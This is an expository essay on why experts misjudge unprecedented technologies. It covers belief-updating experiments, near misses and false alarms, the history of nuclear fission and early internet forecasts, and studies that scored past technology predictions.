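Complexity can also make people react less. Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich (2026) gave 1,036 US residents professional forecasts of inflation and found that people changed their expectations less when the forecast was more complex. They complicated the message, whereas Ba and her coauthors complicated the set of possible answers. People may discount a message they find hard to follow, yet overreact to a simple message about a complicated world. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, add that people who neglect several features of a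 problem at once can overreact to both weak and strong evidence. The pattern that Augenblick and his coauthors found is therefore common but not universal.

### Judging the present and predicting what comes next

The wording of the question can also change whether people react too little or too much. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, told 279 people about imaginary firms that were either good or bad. A good firm's monthly growth averaged 100 and a bad firm's averaged 0, with a lot of random variation around both. Participants saw one month's growth and said, on different occasions, how likely the firm was to be good and what growth they expected the next month.

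The two answers should be the same number. If there is a 70% chance that the firm is good, expected growth is 70% of 100, which is 70. The experimenters had explained this link and tested that participants understood it. Even so, the answers differed greatly:

| Question | Answers that underreacted | Answers that overreacted | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that the firm is good? | 60.5% | 24.2% | 14.6 points |
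| What growth do you expect next month? | 40.2% | 53.3% | 31.9 points |
| Correct change | | | 23.4 points |

Participants seem to have used different shortcuts for the two questions. When judging the firm, they left the starting probability unchanged in 30% of answers. When forecasting growth, they often repeated the figure they had just seen or answered as though they were certain about the firm, giving 100 after a good month and 0 after a bad one. Showing participants their own earlier judgment of the firm barely reduced the gap.

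The evidence that people's forecasts move more than their judgments of the firm is stronger than the evidence that their forecasts overreact. When the researchers kept only answers between 0 and 100 that moved in the right direction, the average forecast no longer overreacted, but it still moved more than the judgment of the firm did. The published version (Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast between the two tasks.

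An expert could easily face both kinds of question about one technology. After a battery passes a test, one colleague may ask whether the design is sound, and another how far the next model will go on a single charge. If the experiment's findings apply here, the expert could be too cautious about the first question and too excited about the second. Two experts who appear to disagree about the evidence may therefore only have answered different questions. Carnegie Mellon University's *Economists Examine How People Infer, Revise Beliefs in Face of New Information* quotes Fan as saying that researchers who want to understand biased reactions outside the laboratory must first understand how people picture the problem.

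### From card decks to unprecedented events

All these experiments gave participants information that nobody has about an unprecedented technology: every possible outcome, its starting probability and how often it produces each kind of evidence. This lets researchers calculate exactly how large an error is, but it means participants don't have to do the hardest parts of an expert's job, such as choosing a reference class and working out what a demonstration would look like if the claim behind it were false.

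The starting probabilities were also fairly high. The lowest was about 9%, for one bag out of eleven, while experts on unprecedented events often have to work with probabilities of 1% or less. So the experiments cannot show how people react to evidence for something they consider nearly impossible.

Most participants were members of the public recruited online, and experts might do better. Augenblick and his coauthors found that errors were smaller after some practice and among people who scored higher on a short reasoning test. But the betting and options markets, where some traders are presumably professionals, show a similar pattern. ECONtribute's *Good news, false expectations?* (2026) reports that both financial professionals and small investors often judge the effect of company news on future returns differently from what standard financial models predict. None of this research measures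 how physicists or engineers react to evidence about their own field.

### After a near miss or a false alarm

A participant judging a card has usually had no earlier chance to be wrong about the same thing. Other experiments examine how one outcome affects the next judgment, starting with near misses, in which a disaster could easily have happened but did not.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students, NASA staff and space contractors to evaluate the manager of an imaginary spacecraft project who had cut corners. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third only luck saved it from failure. People judged the lucky manager about as favorably as the successful one, and more favorably than the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decisions. The experiment is especially relevant because some participants worked in the field they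 were judging.

In another experiment, participants steered a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on through bad weather. Those who learned that the rover had already come through similar weather unharmed were more willing to take the risk. This result is easier to interpret than the Loma Prieta survey because players were told the chance of damage, so the rover's earlier survival gave them no new information about the risk.

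The risk of a new technology is seldom known, so surviving it is some evidence that the risk is low. Suppose an engineer thinks each storm has either a 5% or a 40% chance of wrecking a rover. The rover has an 86% chance of surviving three storms if the lower figure is right and a 22% chance if the higher one is, so surviving all three favors the lower figure with a likelihood ratio of about 4. The engineer is biased only if they become more confident than this evidence justifies. Cheng and colleagues note that near misses can also make people more cautious if they think about the disaster that almost happened instead of the good result.

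False alarms can lead to the same complacency. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had students decide, for a series of nights, whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated when they froze cost much more. The researchers gave students a temperature forecast and advice on whether to salt, and varied how often the advice was a false alarm. When false alarms were very frequent, students trusted the advice less and made worse decisions. But a modest reduction in false alarms made little difference, which suggests that trust does not fall sharply every time a warning proves wrong. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved decisions.

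In both the rover game and the salting task, the experience made people less cautious. Both experiments are therefore evidence about how normalcy bias could grow, but neither tests overcorrection. A test of overcorrection would have to let people dismiss a real danger, show them they had been wrong, and then measure how they weigh evidence for the next danger.

Losing trust after false alarms can be reasonable, since a source that is often wrong deserves less weight. But a good warning system may also be wrong most of the time. If salting costs $1,000 and ice on untreated roads costs $6,000, the town should salt under the C/L rule whenever the chance of ice is above about 17%. On nights with a 20% chance, four out of five warnings will be false alarms, but salting will still be the right decision every time, and the false alarms alone don't show that the forecasts are bad.

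## Case histories: nuclear fission and the internet

Some experts badly underestimated nuclear fission and the internet, others badly overestimated them, and many on both sides published their reasons at the time. A forecaster can be wrong about whether a technology will work, when it will arrive, how much it will change or who will profit from it, and experts who got one of these wrong often got another right. These cases show which step of an argument failed, but not how often experts err, because the cases are famous for their errors.

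In his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*, the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke named two ways of missing a real change. In a "failure of nerve", experts have the facts they need but won't accept the conclusion those facts support. In a "failure of imagination", they reason well from what they know but don't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. A failure of nerve is close to normalcy bias, but a failure of imagination may involve no bias, since nobody can weigh evidence that does not exist yet.

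### Rutherford's "moonshine"

By the time Rutherford spoke to the British Association on September 11, 1933, the public had been hearing about limitless atomic energy for thirty years. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, give many examples, including a chemist who wondered in 1900 whether radium would soon light bicycle lamps, and press claims that an ounce of it could drive a car around the world. In 1932, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium nuclei with a beam of protons in Rutherford's laboratory. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* describes a front page of the time with the claim that the "limitless energy thus released may transform civilisation".

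Rutherford was right about proton beams. Each lithium nucleus that split released about 17 million electron volts (a unit for the energy of single particles), far more than the proton brought in, but only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus. Even if each proton carried just 20,000 electron volts, the machine would use more than 100,000 times as much energy as it released.

Versions of Rutherford's speech differ on whether he was dismissing more than proton beams. A press cable sent the same day, printed in the *Otago Daily Times* as *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), reports him saying that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature* five days later, uses the phrase "the merest moonshine" but paraphrases him. In the version that Badash and colleagues quote, the dismissal applies only "with the means at present at our disposal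 and with our present knowledge". In a 1939 biography, he says "we are not likely ever" to control commercially useful atomic energy. "Moonshine" is well attested, but the "ever", which would turn a remark about 1933 into a forecast, is doubtful.

His later statements fit the cautious version better. In a lecture in January 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could find a way to produce them in quantity with little energy. Fission would do almost exactly that, and because Rutherford came so close to naming the finding that would change his mind, he does not look biased. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog that summarizes a paper by the historian John Jenkin, also describes the 1933 remark as reasonable in context. Clarke counted Rutherford's case as a failure of imagination, which seems fair because the neutron had been discovered only a year before the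 remark, and Rutherford dismissed one method in words that seemed to rule out all of them.

The optimists had not found the right method either. Ernest Lawrence, who was building particle accelerators in California, told reporters that atomic energy was "purely a matter of marksmanship" and that his group would keep trying to hit more nuclei, but better aim never produced net power. The best forecast came from the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, who in 1934 dismissed charged particles as useless for the purpose but said that a reaction that started with neutrons and released more neutrons would solve the problem.

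### Szilard's chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin after Hitler took power, had already had the same idea. In *Reminiscences* (1968), which his widow and a colleague edited from tapes made around 1960, Szilard recalls that a newspaper report of Rutherford's speech set him thinking as he walked around London. If an element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, those two could split two more nuclei, releasing four neutrons, and so on. After 81 doublings, the number of neutrons would exceed the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The reaction would supply its own projectiles, so Rutherford's arithmetic would no longer apply.

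But Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. He favored beryllium, partly because the published mass of helium was wrong. He also took Rutherford a two-stage scheme that relied on the same inefficient proton collisions, and later told a friend that Rutherford had thrown him out. He then proposed testing all 92 elements, which he thought would cost £2,000. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money but failed. On December 21, 1938, after indium had also failed, Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his secret patent on the chain reaction, one day before a journal in Berlin received the paper that proved him right.

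Physicists had good reason to give each of Szilard's candidate elements a low probability of sustaining a chain reaction. If they made a mistake, it was not running a cheap survey of them. His 1934 patent application had already listed uranium among the elements unstable enough to be of interest, and by the C/L rule even a 1% chance of controlling atomic energy would have justified spending £2,000. Yet the survey might still have missed fission, because physicists in Rome were already bombarding uranium with neutrons and did not recognize that they had split it.

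### Four years of splitting uranium unawares

Enrico Fermi's group in Rome spent the spring of 1934 firing neutrons at one element after another. A heavy nucleus usually absorbed the neutron and turned into the next element up. Uranium, number 92, was the heaviest element known, so it should have produced the first atoms of element 93.

The bombarded uranium gave off radiation with at least five different half-lives. In *Possible Production of Elements of Atomic Number Higher than 92*, Fermi (1934) reports that his group compared one product chemically with uranium and other heavy elements, down to lead (number 82). It matched none of them, which suggested an element beyond uranium. Fermi cautioned that one part of the chemical evidence was not very strong and that any definite account of the reactions would be "premature", but most physicists soon accepted the new elements as real.

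In September 1934 Ida Noddack, a German chemist who had helped discover rhenium, pointed out that Fermi had not ruled out the lighter elements. She correctly suggested that the uranium nucleus might be breaking into several large pieces. Segrè recalls in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* that his colleagues in Rome and the leading groups in Berlin and Paris knew of her article. He thought any of them could easily have discovered fission in 1935 if they had grasped its importance. He was equally astonished that Noddack did no experiment of her own.

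They had a physical reason to ignore her. No one had seen a nucleus emit anything heavier than an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons). Theory seemed to explain why, because a fragment has to cross an electrical barrier to escape, and the barrier is far harder for large fragments to cross. According to Pearson (2015), this theory makes a uranium nucleus struck by a slow neutron 10⁻⁴⁵³ times as likely to split into equal halves as to emit an alpha particle.

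No experiment could overcome odds like that if one took them literally, but they depend on the assumption that the neutron knocks a ready-made piece out of the nucleus while the rest stays put. If there was one chance in a thousand that this picture was badly wrong, the probability of fission depended almost entirely on that chance, not on the calculated 10⁻⁴⁵³. In 1936 Niels Bohr replaced this picture with one in which the neutron shares its energy among all the particles in the nucleus. His model removed an assumption behind the old calculation, but it did not show that uranium could split, because the barrier was still there. Researchers still treated the emission of anything heavier than an alpha particle as impossible.

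They also had evidence in Noddack's favor. The measured masses of the elements implied that a uranium nucleus would release about 200 million electron volts if it split in two, but Pearson notes that Fermi apparently never worked this out. The calculation would not have settled the matter, because a nucleus can stay intact even if splitting would release energy, just as a boulder can stay on a ledge even though falling would release energy. Clarke's "failure of nerve" fits this case much better than Rutherford's.

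After that the anomalies accumulated. Fermi's group covered their uranium with aluminum foil to block its natural alpha particles, but the foil also stopped the fission fragments, which would have produced enormous pulses in their detector. Swiss researchers reportedly saw such pulses and blamed the equipment. In 1936 the Berlin chemist Fritz Strassmann found signs of barium, an element just over half as heavy as uranium, and his colleague Lise Meitner told him to throw the results away. In Paris, Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavel Savić found a product that behaved like lanthanum, barium's neighbor, and looked for another explanation. By 1938 the Berlin group needed 16 radioactive species to explain its measurements.

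The foil was bad luck, and Segrè doubted that his group would have understood the pulses anyway. But researchers explained away each of the other anomalies separately and kept the assumption that caused them all. This fission episode resembles normalcy bias more than any of the others. Shells and Pebbles' *The Discovery of Fission and Katharine Way* (2025) examines whether the American physicist Katharine Way and her teacher John Wheeler also missed the discovery.

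Chemistry was also partly to blame. Sime (2015), in *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission*, points out that chemists had wrongly assumed that elements beyond uranium would behave like transition metals such as rhenium, as some fission products do. Pearson (2015), in *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission*, accepts the point but doubts that a correct periodic table would have made Fermi listen, since he had already ignored the warning sign of so many half-lives. Noddack's reputation may have mattered too, because she and her husband had claimed to discover element 43 and other scientists did not believe them. But people did not have to trust her to assess her criticism of Fermi, since they could check for themselves where his list of elements stopped.

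### The evidence that changed their minds

In December 1938 Strassmann and Otto Hahn tried and failed to separate what they thought was radium from the barium they had used to extract it. The same procedure separated real radium from barium as usual. Hahn and Strassmann (1939), in *Concerning the Existence of Alkaline Earth Metals Resulting from Neutron Irradiation*, concluded that as chemists they should call the substance barium, though as "nuclear chemists" they could not yet take a step that "goes against all previous experience in nuclear physics". They acknowledged that a series of coincidences might have misled them. Their hesitation sounds like normalcy bias, but they still published the result, along with the control experiment that made it hard to dismiss.

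Meitner, who had fled to Sweden because of her Jewish descent, worked out an explanation with her nephew Otto Frisch over Christmas. They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid, held together by surface tension and pushed apart by the electrical repulsion between its protons. They estimated that the two forces would cancel at around element 100, which left uranium barely stable, so a single neutron could set it wobbling until it split. The halves would fly apart with about 200 million electron volts of energy, the same amount that the loss of mass implied. In *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, Meitner and Frisch (1939) remark that scientists had considered lighter products before but always rejected them "for physical reasons".

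Frisch tested whether uranium nuclei split on January 13, 1939. *Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment* reports about 15 large pulses a minute from uranium near a neutron source, and none when he removed either the source or the uranium. Physicists who had overlooked fission for four years accepted it within weeks. In Berkeley, J. Robert Oppenheimer first gave what he thought was a proof that it was impossible. A few hours later a colleague showed him the pulses. Within minutes he suggested that fission should also release neutrons, and soon he was talking about bombs.

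The evidence justified such a huge and fast change of mind, because pulses like these are hardly possible unless uranium is splitting. Some newspapers, however, did overcorrect. In May 1939 William Laurence wrote in the *New York Times* that a tiny amount of one form of uranium would blow a hole in the earth 100 miles across.

### Fermi's ten percent

Fission could power a chain reaction only if it released enough spare neutrons. Around the beginning of February 1939, Szilard wanted physicists to keep the possibility of a chain reaction secret from Germany. He asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to speak to Fermi, who had moved to Columbia University, and Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, Fermi said there was only a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and could start a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten percent.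 Rabi replied that such a chance was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

This story comes from Szilard, not Rabi, and he told it about twenty years later, so neither the wording nor the figure is certain. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, the story is part of an argument about AI, and Fermi reconsiders at once. Szilard remembered a disagreement that lasted. Fermi did agree in March to delay publication, after experiments had found the neutrons, but he changed his mind again when a French team published first.

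The ten percent estimate was probably too low. Heavy nuclei have more neutrons per proton than medium-sized ones, so the fragments of a split uranium nucleus start out with too many neutrons, and Szilard saw at once that some should escape. But the fragments could also have lost the excess by turning neutrons into protons. Even if neutrons did escape, there might have been too few to keep a reaction going. Fermi later recalled that a slightly higher or lower number could have decided whether a chain reaction was possible. The measurements that spring suggested an average of 2 to 3.5 neutrons per fission, and the true figure is about 2.5.

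Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative but disagreed about what that meant. Fermi thought it meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant taking precautions as though it would happen. Both courses were consistent with a 10% chance, and getting a better estimate took little time or money. Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium, and with Walter Zinn detected the neutrons from fission in one afternoon.

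Frisch had dismissed the chain reaction for another reason. When a colleague suggested it, he replied that if it were possible, uranium deposits could not exist. Rutherford had similarly once told a friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible, it would have happened long ago. But the absence of a natural reaction would not have shown that one was impossible, because it might require conditions that had not occurred in nature, such as purified uranium among blocks of graphite. The premise that no natural reaction had occurred was also wrong. In 1972 French scientists discovered that a uranium deposit in Gabon had sustained chain reactions about two billion years ago.

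### Bohr and the national effort

In April 1939 Bohr accepted that a bomb was possible in principle. He had worked out that slow neutrons split mainly the isotope uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. He told colleagues in Princeton that it was preposterous to expect anyone to separate enough of it, and that "it would take the entire efforts of a country."

Bohr was roughly right about how hard it would be to build an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and built whole towns for them. Edward Teller remembered Bohr saying afterwards that he had been right, since the Americans had turned the country into a factory. Teller's memory is the only source for that remark, which is an exaggeration. The project cost about $2 billion, less than 1% of what the United States spent on the war.

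Bohr was wrong to conclude that nobody would build a bomb just because it would take an enormous effort. That was a forecast about what governments would do, made a few months before a world war, and physics could not support it. He was also relying on a common belief about how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. In early 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in Birmingham that a few kilograms would be enough, where others had assumed tons, and their result revived a British program that was close to ending. They overcorrected, and their estimate was too low. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium. But they were right on the point that mattered, because even 64 kilograms would fit in an airplane.

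### Setting fire to the atmosphere

Teller asked at a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942 whether a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to fuse the nitrogen in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Similar fears were decades old. Rutherford had joked in 1903 about a wave of atomic disintegration that would turn the globe to helium, and in 1922 the chemist Francis Aston had discussed the detonation of all the world's water but called the chance too remote to take seriously.

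This time physicists could calculate an answer. A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses heat. Hans Bethe soon concluded that nitrogen would lose heat far too fast for a reaction to spread, and the group continued with the bomb. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a fuller version of the calculation in 1946, a year after the first test. They made assumptions that favored ignition, and even at the temperature where ignition was most likely, the air would radiate about 1.6 times as much energy as the reactions produced. Real bombs would be far cooler than that.

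According to a popular story, the Manhattan Project's leaders had agreed to stop if the risk of igniting the atmosphere exceeded three in a million. The story comes from an article the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing the physicist Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe rejected it, and the 1946 report on the risk contains no such number.

Teller was not overcorrecting when he asked whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. He had a specific mechanism in mind, the calculation took little work, and the physicists gave up the fear when the results did not support it. They could not be entirely certain, though, because a calculation can leave something out. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, designed at Los Alamos, exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had treated one form of lithium as inert. "Ignition of the Atmosphere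 with Nuclear Bombs", the 1946 Los Alamos report on Teller's question, ends by recommending more work.

### Electricity "too cheap to meter"

Lewis Strauss, a New York banker, was one of the first people Szilard told about atomic bombs. By 1954 Strauss was chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, and on September 16 he told science writers at a dinner that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter".

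The quotation is genuine, but people still dispute its meaning. Strauss's son later said that his father had been thinking of fusion, on which the commission was working in secret. The sentence mentions neither fission nor fusion. But just before it, Strauss listed what scientists had achieved in "fifteen short years", a period that began in 1939 with the discovery of fission. Badash and colleagues also think he meant ordinary nuclear plants, and his listeners would almost certainly have thought so too. "Too cheap to meter" also need not mean free, since many American homes then paid a flat fee for water.

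Other experts had been more cautious. Szilard had told Strauss in 1939 that he did not expect nuclear power to pay, and General Electric's head of research, C. Guy Suits, warned in 1951 that it would be expensive. Uranium fuel is cheap for the energy it holds, but most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the plant, and cheaper fuel does not reduce that cost. Strauss correctly expected nuclear power to work but overestimated how much it would lower electricity bills.

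The Atomic Energy Commission's official forecasts are better evidence of what experts believed than a single phrase in a speech. In 1962 the commission told President Kennedy that nuclear plants could supply half of US electricity by 2000. In the early 1970s it expected around 1,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. The country had about 98 gigawatts that year, which supplied a fifth of its electricity.

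Part of the error came from overestimating demand for electricity. American electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year. At that rate, it would have reached more than six times its 1973 level by 2000, but it only doubled. Construction costs also soared, and utilities canceled more than 100 reactors they had ordered, some of them before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The forecasters had extended a familiar trend, as an expert with normalcy bias might, and as a result they greatly overestimated the growth of nuclear power.

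The commission was also hopeful about peaceful nuclear explosives. From 1957 its Project Plowshare studied how to blast harbors, canals and gas wells with nuclear bombs. The explosions worked. A 1962 test in Nevada dug a crater almost 400 meters wide, and a Soviet program later used a bomb to put out a gas well fire. But digging spread fallout, which the 1963 test ban treaty prohibited from crossing borders, and gas from Plowshare's wells was too radioactive to sell. Plowshare's supporters had shown that a bomb could move earth cheaply but gave little thought to whether anyone would accept the results. The program ended in 1977.

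### Three forecasts against the internet

In February 1995 *Newsweek* published "The Internet? Bah!", an essay by Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had spent two decades online and was known for tracking down a hacker. He wrote that "no online database will replace your daily newspaper" and mocked the idea that people would buy books over the network.

Most of what Clifford Stoll observed about the internet in his February 1995 Newsweek essay was accurate. He had searched online for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar and found many useless files. He noted that there was no trustworthy way to send money online, and that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the internet did in a month. His mistake was to treat these gaps as permanent when people were already working on them. Netscape released a system for encrypting payments that same month, and Amazon sold its first books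 in July. The essay is a clear example of forecasting from a technology's present level when the trend is what matters.

But Stoll was arguing against people who said that shops would soon be obsolete, and on timing he did better than they did. Online sales made up less than 1% of US retail in 2000 and were still only about 16% in 2024. He had also complained about unfiltered information, harassment and anonymous threats, and few people would now call that a failure of imagination. (In 2010 he cheerfully described the essay as a howler.)

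Metcalfe, who co-invented the Ethernet system for connecting computers, made a different kind of error by raising a false alarm. In December 1995 he predicted in the magazine *InfoWorld* that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". Lists of bad predictions usually put him with the skeptics, although he was predicting a disruption. He had noticed real strains, including traffic that was outgrowing the network's capacity. In August 1996 America Online, then with about six million subscribers, went down for 19 hours. The internet as a whole survived because companies kept adding capacity to meet demand. Metcalfe's prediction did include a date, so it could be proved wrong. In April 1997 he put his column in a blender with some liquid and drank it in front of a conference audience.

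In June 1998, the economist Paul Krugman wrote in *Red Herring*, a technology business magazine, that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's". When a journalist asked him about the sentence in 2013, Krugman said he had written it for an anniversary issue of the *New York Times Magazine*, as a playful look back from the future. He seems to have confused it with a 1996 article that fits that description but does not contain the sentence.

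Krugman was arguing against "Metcalfe's law", which holds that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users, because the number of possible connections grows at roughly that rate. He made the good objection that most people have nothing to say to each other. In 2006 the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and two colleagues proposed that value grows more like n × log(n), where n is the number of users. Under Metcalfe's law, a network that grows from 100 million users to a billion becomes 100 times as valuable. Under the more cautious formula it becomes about 11 times as valuable, which is still a large increase. Krugman had found a flaw in an argument for a huge effect, but it did not follow, as he concluded, that the effect would be small.

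He also predicted that growth would slow drastically, yet the number of users rose from under 200 million in 1998 to about a billion in 2005. The economic effect by his deadline is harder to judge. US productivity grew about twice as fast between 1995 and 2004 as in the two decades before, then slowed again. Economists credit much of the gain to information technology, but no one can cleanly separate the internet's effect from that of computers in general.

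### Traffic that doubled every 100 days

While Krugman was predicting a slowdown, the telecommunications industry was telling investors that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. This claim came from UUNET, which ran one of the largest networks and belonged to the phone company WorldCom. The US Commerce Department repeated it in a report in April 1998. At that rate, traffic would be more than 12 times as large after a year.

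Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman, both at AT&T, checked this in 1998 by collecting whatever traffic figures they could find. They found that traffic was roughly doubling each year. Odlyzko kept the estimates up to date, and they can be compared with what the industry's claim would have implied from the end of 1996:

| End of year | Odlyzko's estimate for US backbone networks (terabytes a month) | If traffic had doubled every 100 days |
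|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

By the end of 2000 the claim was too high by a factor of at least 1,000. It had been true in 1995 and 1996, when traffic grew about tenfold a year as the web reached the general public. People kept quoting that rate after growth slowed, and outsiders could not easily catch the error because the companies kept their traffic figures private. WorldCom had an obvious interest in a number that made its network look extremely valuable.

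Acting on this claim, telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, while new equipment multiplied the amount of data each fiber could carry. By 2002, according to the research firm TeleGeography, only about 3% of the installed fiber was in use. Global Crossing, which had spent more than $10 billion on a worldwide network, filed for bankruptcy that January. WorldCom admitted to a vast accounting fraud and then filed in July, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

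Yet the builders were right that people would want enormous amounts of data. Even at Odlyzko's slower rate, traffic grows 32-fold in five years. But they overestimated how much of that traffic would come before their debts fell due, and they were wrong about who would profit. A Singapore company bought control of Global Crossing for $250 million, and the cheap capacity left over from the boom helped businesses founded after the cables were laid, such as YouTube.

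## What scored samples of past technology forecasts show

The forecasts by Rutherford, Stoll and Strauss are famous because they look so wrong today, so we cannot use cases like these to judge whether experts more often expect too little change or too much. People who compile lists of bad predictions pick the striking ones, and nobody remembers a correct remark that cars would not fly by 2000. Selection also affects which forecasts reach the public in the first place. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, the psychologist explains that a television guest who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia gets the attention over one who thinks things will probably stay as they are.

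Some of the quotations are also wrong. Many lists quote Charles Duell, who ran the US Patent Office in 1899, as saying that everything that can be invented has been invented, but there is no good evidence that he said it. Rutherford's "moonshine" remark is a subtler case, since the word "ever" in it is doubtful.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003) reprints experiments from 1975 in which Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group judged the chances of four possible endings without knowing what had happened. He told each of four other groups that a different ending was the real one. Students told nothing gave a British victory about a 34% chance, while those told that the British won said it had been 57% likely. False reports had the same effect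 as true ones. In a second experiment, students tried to answer as they would have without the report and still gave the reported ending too much probability. In a third, they overestimated what other students had known.

Attempts to replicate this have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. But Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that many of the expert forecasters Tetlock studied claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had. Anyone who reads old forecasts today may likewise feel that it was obvious which inventions would succeed and which would fail.

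### What a fair sample needs

In a fairer test, researchers choose a source, such as a book or a government report, and collect every forecast in it, including the dull ones. They decide what counts as correct before they score any of them. Ideally, the forecasters also stated probabilities, and somebody recorded what a simple method or an ordinary educated person would have predicted at the time.

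Few old forecasts are clear enough to score reliably. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 forecast of "general immunization" against bacteria and viruses by 2000 could mean one universal vaccine or just a good supply of separate ones. Both examples come from *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a 2019 review by Luke Muehlhauser for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He found no study of a large and varied set of forecasts, made ten or more years ahead, that avoided such problems.

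### Counting the inventions that arrived

The simplest studies take a list of predicted inventions and count how many arrived. These lists can reveal many false alarms but hardly any misses, because an invention that nobody expected isn't on the list.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each one from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and counted an average of 2 or lower as accurate. About 45% of the forecasts met that standard. Business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes were among the best rated. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining, which Project Plowshare was still pursuing in 1967, were among the worst. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were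 accurate, so the other eight fields together must have averaged below 45%.

Muehlhauser (2017) argues that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind their list. They also gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at anything from 5 to 1 against to 5 to 1 on, which means probabilities between 17% and 83%. Everything on the main list should therefore have had a chance above 83%. (The judges could also answer "Not Yet", so some of the failures may only be late.)

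In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory reported a better record for forecasts made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the forecasts' overall accuracy as 76%. Here too, forecasts about gathering and processing information did much better than forecasts about physical effects. But the higher score may reflect easier predictions, and the two studies have no common measure of difficulty.

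*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is unusually useful because its sample includes predictions that things would stay the same. Fewer than half of the predictions, all made by Americans in those fifty years, had come true or were on the way to doing so. If the forecasters had mostly been too dismissive, their predictions of continuity should have failed more often than their predictions of change, and the reverse should have happened if they had mostly been too excitable. Wise found no significant difference in accuracy between the two kinds of prediction, although a small one could have escaped notice. Knowing the particular field did not make forecasts more accurate, and predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Strauss's forecast about nuclear power fits that last finding.

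### The science fiction writers, and who does the scoring

Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted a sample of people whose fame did not depend on being right. He asked the research firm Arb Research to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Arb collected about a third of their nonfiction, left out the novels and stories, and pulled out every prediction it could find. The results below cover predictions at least 30 years ahead:

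| Writer | All predictions correct | Technology predictions correct | Technology predictions correct if ambiguous ones count as failures | "Difficult" predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 48% (11 of 23) | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 43% (85 of 196) | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 35% (14 of 40) | 6% (1 of 17) |

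Asimov predicted in 1964 that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, though a crewed expedition would be in preparation. Clarke expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by 1983. Karnofsky noticed that many of Clarke's successes were predictions that progress would not be too exciting. The bad predictions Karnofsky picks out, such as Clarke's factories for extracting metals from seawater, mostly overestimated change, though his tables don't separate predictions of too much change from predictions of too little.

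Asimov's 73% depends on leaving out eight ambiguous predictions, and scorers can disagree about the rest. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model score one of Asimov's articles by nearly the same rules. The model matched ten predictions to ones that Arb had scored, and it gave seven of them the same score as Arb did.

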